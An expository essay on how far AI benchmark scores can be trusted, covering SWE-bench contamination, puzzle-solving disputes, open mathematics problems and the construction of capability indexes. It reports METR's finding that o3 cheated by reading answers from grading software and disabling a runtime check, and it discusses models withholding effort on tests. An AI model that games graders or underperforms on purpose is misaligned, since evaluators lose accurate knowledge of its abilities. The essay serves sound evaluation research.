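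OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and urged others to do the same. Progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One rejected any working solution that did not include a function named `get_annotation`. Other tests checked for fixes to bugs that the description left out.

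About 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16%, are flawed. If passing them requires inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%, barely above the record.

Models have solved some problems using information that the problem descriptions did not contain. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of the benchmark score, slightly more than the industry's gain over the previous six months.

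To see how far this went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns about each problem, while a separate model judged how much they recalled. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the report for some problems. Given only a problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the new line of code and its location. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed parts of them, so OpenAI had another model check the most serious cases for leaks. Recall under questioning doesn't prove that a model relied on memory when it took the test, but OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen.

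Flawed tests, which fail correct answers, and contamination, which lets models pass without the tested ability, made each other worse. When most of the problems still unsolved are unfair, the easiest way to gain points is to have seen the answers. As a result, the benchmark had begun to rank models near the top of the scale by how many of the answers they had seen.

OpenAI recommended another public benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its questioning found fewer and milder signs of contamination. OpenAI later audited that benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments and charities pay for tests that independent organizations keep private, refresh every month or generate at the moment of use. This would make answers harder to memorize, but someone would still have to check that each new item was fair, and using six engineers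 per problem is expensive.

### Practice and graders

As with the ARC puzzles, a developer can raise a score by training a model on items like those in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this training on the test task, and compare it to a student preparing for an exam. It isn't cheating, but it makes comparisons between models unreliable, because some have had this training and others haven't. When they gave every model the same extra training of this kind before testing it, the newer models lost most of their apparent advantage over older ones built with a similar amount of computation. The newer models had been better prepared for multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, but were probably not much better otherwise.

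Such practice is useful if a company needs a model to answer multiple-choice questions, but it makes the score a less reliable sign of general knowledge or reasoning.

The remaining way to get a false pass is to exploit the grading software. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had done this in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. In one task, instead of writing a fast program, o3 searched the grading software's memory for the right answer, which the software had already calculated, returned that answer, and disabled the check on running time. On a second set of tasks, o3 cheated in fewer than 1% of attempts. METR thought o3 probably cheated more on the first set because it could see how the scoring worked. The cheating attempts would have received excellent scores, and METR had to read the records of what the model did to find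 them.

### Problems nobody had solved

Pfungst's strictest trials used questions to which nobody present knew the answer. Nobody at all knows the answer to an open problem in mathematics, so training data cannot contain the proof, and whoever states the problem cannot give away the answer by accident. A model may have practised on thousands of similar problems, as mathematicians also do.

By this standard, AI systems did very well in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. AI systems found some of the solutions, and people working closely with AI found others, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

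Brute force does not seem to explain most of the AI results among the top 300 problems. A program can sometimes disprove a general claim by trying a huge number of cases until one fails, much as Deep Blue tried moves, but counterexamples made up only about a fifth of these results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share, 21%, in the largest single batch, which covered 372 problems and was released by OpenAI on 6 October. OpenAI classed 63% of these problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

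Even open problems can occasionally have leaked answers, because a problem can stay listed as open after someone has solved it. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but some of the solutions were years old and had gone unnoticed. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but Bloom pointed out that it had found existing solutions in published papers. Checking that a solution to an obscure problem is new therefore requires a literature search. Nobody could have overlooked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though, because mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859.

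Mathematical proofs can also be checked unusually strictly. Researchers can write them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a persuasive but faulty argument fails. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42% of OpenAI's 372 results, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. Across all 372 results, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 within days, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. Human referees also miss errors. When the company Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups into Lean, it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

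The computer checks only that the proof establishes the statement as someone has written it in code. If that statement differs from the original problem, a valid proof can still be a false pass. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that all the statements matched their problems. Some are easier to check than others. One of the October papers proved that a large region contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a weaker result than the Riemann hypothesis. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so there is little room for a mistake.

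With these checks in place, solving a famous open problem comes about as close to a false-pass rate of zero as any test has. A solution is very strong evidence that AI systems can find long, original proofs that the best mathematicians had looked for and missed. It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the model alone. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October results, and the zeta function result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, which used about three hours of computing per problem.

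Such results are also evidence about mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes them as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research, and notes that solved problems vary widely in importance. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concludes that mathematical discovery has probably sped up but that the value of the new work is hard to measure. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical uses for the October results, but he expected some to follow if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in them.

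Success in mathematics may not carry over to work where checking an answer is slow or a matter of judgement, such as running a company or treating a patient. A model can try a proof, have a computer find the error and try again as often as its owner will pay for, which few other jobs allow. Skill at a field's hardest problems also does not guarantee skill at its easiest. Nguyen notes that language models able to solve research-level problems have asserted that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. A difficult exam works as a test of a student's general competence because a person who can solve the harder problems can almost certainly solve the easier ones. Machines need separate tests of the easier skills because this inference does not hold for them.

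A model's failure on an open problem is much less informative than a success. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, so the model made no publishable progress on roughly nine in ten. This failure rate is harder to interpret than a low exam score because nobody knows how hard the remaining problems are, and some may have no solution.

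## Low scores that hide an ability

A failure on a benchmark question directly shows only that one system, with one setup, did not produce an answer that the scorer accepted. It can look like proof that the model lacks the ability, because a benchmark question should have a solution, while an open problem may not. If scores are read as the distance models still have to go, each failure by a model that has the ability makes that distance look larger than it is.

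A model can fail a test even though it has the ability being tested. Some of these failures come from poor elicitation, such as a confusing prompt or a missing tool. Others come from faulty questions, or from a model that does less than it can.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish competence, the knowledge or ability a creature has, from performance, what it does when tested. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for language. A native speaker of English who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

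*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that when a machine fails at something people can do, researchers should ask whether it lacks the ability or something else kept it from showing the ability, as psychologists do with babies and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows instead, they stared longer at objects that floated than at objects resting on a surface, which revealed some knowledge of gravity. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but they may just have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who picked up some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since signing doesn't require a human vocal tract, this result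 made chimpanzees' failure to speak much better evidence that they lack the ability to learn a language.

Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, with an example of each from image recognition:

- Researchers can give the machine a human limitation. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a program call a cat a dog. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several such programs. The changes that still fooled them made the cat look like a dog to people too, at least at a glance.
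- They can give people a machine's limitation. Some programs label a patch of visual noise "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list that doesn't include "meaningless pattern". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels, they agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.
- They can fit the task to each. People recognize an object from a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks below a critical size, and then their accuracy plunges. Programs seemed to decline gradually, but researchers had chosen the pieces by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose pieces by testing the program, its accuracy plunged as well.

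Firestone accepts one failure as a real gap in the kind of network tested. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, which people find very easy, and all nine did about as well as guessing. The same networks easily learned to judge whether two shapes touched. Neither eyesight nor a restricted list of answers could explain the failure to judge sameness.

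When a test compares machines with people, the human standard needs checking too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against scoring other creatures or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do, a mistake Buckner named "anthropofabulation".

### Obstacles in the setup

A poor prompt can hide an ability. In the conversation test, GPT-4.5's score doubled when the prompt gave it a persona. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites a finding by Hu and Frank that task demands unrelated to the ability being tested can also hide what a language model can do.

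Missing tools can lower a score even more. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) had models reconstruct a hidden formula one term at a time. In each example, every term is on or off, and the label is 1 if an odd number of terms are on. The model receives the terms found so far and a batch of new examples. It has to work out which known terms are on in each example, cancel their effect on the label and infer the next term from what remains. The method is the same at every stage, but the model has more terms to track. With 255 known terms, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never found the next one without tools, but almost always did when they could write and run code. GPT-5.6 Sol has also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, so its score without tools is a poor guide to its ability in mathematics.

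Limits on time, memory and output length can also hide an ability. ARC-AGI scores rose when o3 had more computation and when GPT-6.2 Astra could keep its earlier reasoning.

A scorer that accepts only one form of answer can also reject correct answers, as some of the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified did. But more lenient marking doesn't always help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) found in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that when a model broke the required format, its reasoning had often gone wrong too, and they got better results by discarding such answers than by repairing them.

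Finally, mistakes in the test itself can lower scores, regardless of the models' ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that errors in a benchmark can make scores level off below 100%.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Several of these problems came up together in an argument about puzzles. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The researchers, all at Apple, wanted tasks that they could make harder without changing the rules, and chose four:

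- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. Only one disk moves at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, two rows of *n* pieces swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
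- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and none of the models could run code. The models solved the small puzzles but almost none beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below the token limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

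In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment for the low scores. The strongest objection was that the experiment included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution. A model that correctly answered "this is impossible" would have scored zero. In Blocks World, the prompt specified the shortest solution, which can be extremely hard to find, but any solution received credit.

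Lawsen also argued that the models stopped because their answers were getting too long. One had written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." But at about 10 tokens a move, an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens, and a 12-disk solution takes 41,000, which is still within the limit. In the first version, Lawsen had calculated that solutions would stop fitting near seven disks, close to the observed collapse, because Lawsen assumed that models wrote out the whole list of moves again at every step. After readers pointed out that they didn't, Lawsen suggested that models stop earlier than they need to.

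Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs, but kept their conclusion. Their best evidence was that the first wrong move came too early for lack of space to be the cause. In the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, it came at around move 40. With ten disks and 1,023 moves, it typically came within the first 100. On River Crossing, models were failing with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

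Long answers cause trouble in another way, because small errors compound when a single mistake spoils the whole solution. Lawsen made this point about tokens, and it applies equally to moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution, 1% error per move | Chance of a perfect solution, 0.1% error per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

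A steady error rate of 1% per move is therefore enough to make performance appear to collapse between five and ten disks. Pass-or-fail scoring exaggerates the drop, since a list with one wrong move gets the same zero as gibberish.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate per move must have risen with the size of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. It solved the five-disk puzzle nearly every time. If that means 95% of the time, it got about 0.17% of moves wrong, and at that rate it should have solved the eight-disk puzzle about two-thirds of the time. But almost all the eight-disk solutions in its reasoning were wrong.

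The two sides also disagreed about tools. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy, though from only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and compared the request to a student wanting to use software in an exam on doing integrals by hand. They are right that reciting a famous program is weak evidence of understanding, so Lawsen's test could easily pass a model that doesn't understand the puzzle. But the exam comparison works only if the aim is to test execution by hand. A student who slips on line 100 of a 1,023-line calculation may still understand integration well.

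### What later tests found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used only solvable versions of River Crossing, and the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, a task that can take 200 moves. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, the size that Shojaee and colleagues had used for three pairs. It did badly only with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Most of the River Crossing collapse was therefore due to impossible puzzles or weaker models.

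The Tower of Hanoi result held up better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far, so no single answer had to be long. Gemini still failed at around eight disks. Two copies working together had trouble with as few as four, often making legal moves back and forth without progress.

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) also expected step-by-step play to help. They connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a simulated puzzle that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position each time. The models did worse than when they wrote the whole solution at once, because they got stuck in loops. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

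Meyerson and colleagues split the task up more thoroughly, and their system solved a 20-disk puzzle, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write long reasoning before it answers. Each request covered a single move and contained only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The software discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of any other.

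If the model gives the right answer with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins a vote with a lead of *k* with probability:

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.999, a million moves without voting would contain about 1,000 errors. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of a wrong decision to about one in a billion per move, and the chance of any error in the whole puzzle to about 0.1%.

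Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate for a single isolated move hardly changed as they added disks. This suggests that the earlier models' error rate rose because they had to produce a long sequence in one response, not because the puzzle was larger. As with the persona prompt, some of the credit belongs to the engineers, who divided up the task and supplied the strategy, although it was the one that models most often suggest on their own.

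Voting fails if the model is usually wrong about a particular move. When the model is right 40% of the time (*p* = 0.4), the right answer wins only 23% of votes if the winner needs a lead of three, and 8% if it needs a lead of six. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports this pattern in Checker Jumping. On most moves, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made almost no errors, but they were wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. The hard moves mostly differed between models, so they were not simply the puzzle's most difficult positions.

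Pushkin and Abbé had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, and combined predictions that started from neighbouring positions. A mistake often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. With 13 pieces on each side (195 moves), o4-mini's success rate rose from 0% with isolated moves to 76%. GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 80% with 17 pieces a side, and the open model Qwen3 from 0% to 60% with 16. In the original experiment, models had been collapsing at four a side. Pushkin and Abbé also put the strategy in the prompt, so the models improved at carrying out a plan rather than finding one.

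Newer models still fail when they have to work without such help. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than half beyond some level of difficulty, and longer reasoning did not reliably prevent it. The researchers take the sudden drop as a sign that the models match patterns, because they think real reasoning would decline gradually. Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi contradicts this. It multiplies a fixed success rate over every move, as in the table above, and they note that this makes accuracy collapse sharply.

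Models are unreliable at carrying out long, exact procedures in a single response without tools, even when the prompt explains how, and output limits don't account for this. But some of the same kinds of model solved far larger puzzles under a different procedure, so the broader conclusion that they lack general problem-solving ability does not follow. Shojaee and colleagues had themselves noticed that supplying the method didn't help, which pointed to execution as the weakness.

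### Withheld effort

Better prompts and more time may not raise the score of a model that does less than it can. For example, a model might complete 30% of a set of coding tasks when the prompt gives one purpose for the work, but only 20% of the same tasks when the prompt gives another.

Someone who saw only the second result would underestimate the model's coding ability by a third. Averaging more runs would not correct the error, because every run would have the same stated purpose. A tester could detect the error by changing the stated purpose while keeping the work the same, as Pfungst kept the question the same and changed what the questioner knew. A similar comparison could help explain why models wrote less as Apple's puzzles got harder. If the models wrote more and did better when asked for a complete answer of any length, their short answers would be a poor measure of their ability.

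### Before a failure counts as a gap

Testers first need to show that the task is possible under the limits they set for the model. A program can check this for a puzzle. For other tasks, a person can try the questions with the same instructions, tools and answer format. Testers then need to read the failed answers to separate mistakes, such as an illegal move at step 40, from lists of moves that break off halfway and call for another run.

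Testers also need to try changing the setup more than once, preferably with help from people who want the model to succeed. Three groups broke the Tower of Hanoi into smaller steps, and only the third found that this helped.

Suppose there is an even chance that a system has an ability, that a system with the ability passes half the time with any given setup, and that one without it passes 5% of the time. One failure lowers the chance that the system has the ability from 50% to about 34%. Failures with four independent setups lower it to about 7%. But four rewordings of one prompt are not independent and may all fail for the same reason, just as extra votes repeatedly reinforced o4-mini's mistakes on its hard moves. A useful series of tests varies the wording, the tools, the time allowed, the way the task is divided and its stated purpose.

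Any help given to the model must not do the part being tested. Putting the strategy in the prompt is fair in a test of execution but invalidates a test of planning. Extra attempts also make false passes more likely. In the same example, a system without the ability has about a 19% chance of passing at least one of the four tests. When a new setup works, testers should therefore try it again on fresh questions before they conclude that the ability was there all along.

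## What many benchmarks measure together

Repeating one test with new questions and setups makes its result more reliable, but doesn't show that the ability extends beyond that kind of test. Passing different kinds of tests might show this. Suppose again that the chance a system has some general ability is 0.2, and that 90% of systems with the ability pass a given test, but so do 30% of systems without it. One pass multiplies the odds by 3 and raises the chance to 43%. Passes on three such tests multiply the odds by 27 and raise it to 87%, as long as systems that pass one test without the ability are no more likely than others without it to pass the rest. If all three tests share a flaw, and the same systems exploit it each time, the second and third passes add no evidence of the ability.

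### The museum of everything

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no dataset can stand for all of vision or language, because every dataset is finite and somebody made it at a particular time from the material at hand. They compare benchmarks of general ability to a museum in a 1974 Sesame Street storybook that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside, and they write that the solution to its problem "is not to add more rooms".

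GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, is a set of English tasks. Its creators asked colleagues to suggest tasks, received 30 suggestions, and cut these to fewer than ten, partly by ruling out tasks with licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. The image benchmark ImageNet took its categories from a database of English words, and 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States, compared with about 1% each from China and India. Yet when a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's successor in January 2021, the company called this an important milestone toward general AI.

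A poll of only 1,000 people can describe a country of millions because pollsters can draw names at random from a list of the population. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that require understanding language, so GLUE's tasks could not be chosen that way. The margin of error on a GLUE score therefore covers new questions of the same kinds, but not other kinds of task. This is a strong objection to treating the score as an estimate of general ability, but a weaker one to treating it as evidence, since a system that does badly at most of GLUE's tasks is unlikely to be good at English in general.

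Averaging scores across tasks is also a problem because tasks need different levels of accuracy, a point Raji and colleagues take from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff. Being right 80% of the time may be good enough for sorting irises, but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. For broad questions about a system, Raji and colleagues recommend other methods, such as studying its errors or removing its parts one at a time to see what each contributes.

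Validity theory, the study of what test scores can justify, allows broad claims but requires more support for them. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the image of a bridge from a score to a conclusion, which can fail if any span fails. A claim about a whole ability must meet more conditions than a claim about performance on similar questions. A decision based on the score must meet still more, including having a rule that reflects the benefits and drawbacks of acting on it.

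*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The paper treats this as reasonable evidence that the system can answer textbook linear algebra questions, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert, which also takes common sense and adaptability. Even the claim about linear algebra needs checking, because Olympiad problems are meant to be solvable with school mathematics.

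These conditions are still needed when many results agree. In a 2017 contest that Freiesleben and Zezulka describe, researchers received survey data on more than 4,200 American families and tried to predict six outcomes for the children at age 15, such as their school grades. They submitted 160 models, and all did poorly. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best score for any outcome was 0.23. Every model relied on the same survey, so these results don't show that nobody can predict how lives turn out. When researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, they found that one child with better grades than predicted had strong support from people outside the household, which the survey had not recorded.

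### How researchers build benchmarks

Most benchmarks meet few of the conditions for a broad claim. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, starting from 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. Keyword searches and a language model narrowed these down, and 29 experts read the remaining papers.

Of the benchmarks reviewed, 78.2% defined the concept they tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has several meanings, so two tests of it may give different results because they use different definitions.

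Sampling was often weak too. At least 27% of the benchmarks took some or all of their items from whatever data was easy to get. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined set of possible tasks. Convenient items can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. For instance, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score on its questions doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

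Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used margins of error or statistical tests when comparing models. If one model gets 70% of 200 questions right and another gets 74% of a similar set, the margin of error on the difference is about nine points either way, so the second model may not be better.

The experts' classifications are uncertain. When two experts read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also found that 42.6% of the benchmarks took at least some of their items from earlier benchmarks, so two tests with different names may give similar results because they share some of the same questions.

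### Tests that should agree and tests that should differ

Psychologists expect tests of the same trait to correlate strongly, which they call convergent validity, and tests of different traits to correlate less, which they call discriminant validity. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both by measuring several traits with several methods. Researchers might measure shyness and honesty, each with a questionnaire and with ratings by friends. If the shyness questionnaire correlates more strongly with the honesty questionnaire than with friends' ratings of shyness, it is probably measuring how people fill in questionnaires.

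In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this check to AI. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen tested capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 tested aspects of safety such as bias and refusing harmful requests. They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had problems with answer formats. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how closely the two benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed.

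Tests of the same capability ranked models similarly, but so did most tests of different capabilities. A model's rank on a reasoning test predicted its rank on a knowledge test about as well as it predicted its rank on another reasoning test. Summarization was the only capability whose tests ranked models differently from the rest. Among safety tests, two tests of bias or two tests of refusal often agreed weakly or not at all. That may be because the tests are bad or because "bias" covers several different things.

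One popular bias test, BBQ, seems to measure reasoning more than bias. A typical question is which of Maria and John is strong, given only that they often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. On average, BBQ accuracy's correlation with scores on reasoning tests was 0.15 higher than its correlation with scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues point out that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

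They also tested whether a benchmark's score format mattered more than the concept it measured. For the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, they predicted how closely each pair would agree based on whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that had to match a key, and free answers graded by another language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for shared format and 0.138 for shared concept, so format counted about twice as much. When they reduced format to two categories, graded by a language model or not, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and sharing a concept no longer helped predict agreement.

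These coefficients come from benchmarks that happened to exist, and not every concept appeared in every format, so the calculation cannot fully separate the two influences. It also left out the knowledge tests, so it doesn't explain why they agreed so well with the reasoning tests. The wide range of models might also explain that agreement. The open models alone ran from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Height goes with vocabulary among schoolchildren of all ages, because older children are taller and know more words, but the link mostly disappears among ten-year-olds. Similarly, if larger models are better at everything, knowledge and reasoning will look like one ability in a mixed group, even if they would separate among models of similar strength. Desai and colleagues suggest that future work remove this general dimension first.

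### Turning many scores into one

If capability tests mostly rank models in the same order, researchers can try to summarize them with one number. Psychologists developed item response models for a similar purpose, to compare students who took different exams. The simplest gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and makes the chance of a right answer depend only on the difference:

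chance of a right answer = s(ability − difficulty), where s(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function s is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% when it is two units above and 27% when it is one unit below.

Desai and colleagues used this model to check their finding about knowledge and reasoning. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted it once with a single ability per AI model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They scored each version on held-back answers by the chance that it would rate a right answer as more likely to be right than a wrong one. Using separate abilities raised this score by 0.011 on average when one benchmark tested knowledge and the other reasoning, and by 0.016 when both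 tested reasoning. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks were therefore no easier to tell apart than two reasoning benchmarks. The method could detect a real difference, since the score rose by 0.062 when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. Models that do well on one of these tend to do badly on the other.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks:

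score = s(*a* × (*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is its steepness. A benchmark is steep if its questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most to passing most of them. With a steepness of 3, a model whose capability is one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 95%, while with a steepness of 0.5 it scores 62%.

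Nobody can observe any of these values directly, but overlapping results make it possible to work them out. Here is a small made-up example with three models, P, Q and R:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | not tested |
| Q | 88% | 27% |
| R | not tested | 73% |

If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0 and the steepness of both tests at 1, P's score of 50% means its capability is 0, and Q's 88% means its capability is 2. Q scored 27% on the hard test, which puts it one unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. R scored 73% there, so its capability is 4. P and R never took the same test, but the formula predicts that P would get about 5% on the hard one and R about 98% on the easy one. Estimating a test's steepness as well requires results from at least two models of different capability. If two models two units apart score 27% and 73%, the steepness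 is 1, and if they score 12% and 88%, it is 2.

Errors spread through the same links. Suppose that Q had seen some of the easy test's answers in training and would otherwise have scored 73%. Its real capability would be 1, which would put the hard test's difficulty at 2 and R's capability at 3. The contamination would therefore have raised R's estimated capability by one unit, even though R never took the easy test.

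With real data, no set of values fits every score exactly. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their program adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses to make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a small penalty for extreme values. The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving every steepness. Ho and colleagues therefore set one benchmark's difficulty at 0 and its steepness at 1. This fixes the scale's zero point and unit, but it does not show whether a one-unit gap means the same thing everywhere on the scale.

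The index launched with nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models in the current version. Epoch AI also estimates the uncertainty of the index's results, according to its *Methodology*. Developers may publish only their best scores, so Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects other scores from independent leaderboards. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that the index can still overestimate models whose developers have optimized them for particular benchmarks.

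One number per model explains benchmark scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But the formula would produce a number for every model even if capability were not a single thing, so its errors matter too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Epoch AI analyzed nearly the same data and found a second dimension, strong programming combined with weak vision and mathematics, which it called "Claudiness".

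A single scale is harder to defend when it includes people as well as AI. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so they have no single difficulty. It rates each test-taker on four abilities instead of one.

The index measures performance on a particular mix of benchmarks, so its meaning also depends on which ones are included. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though no model would have answered any more questions. They think their collection probably leans towards subjects like mathematics and reasoning.

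### What the common factor is

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and suggested that a single general intelligence, which he called *g*, explained this. Researchers now look for the same pattern by calculating the combination of test scores that captures as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. In people, this combination usually captures 40% to 60% of the variation.

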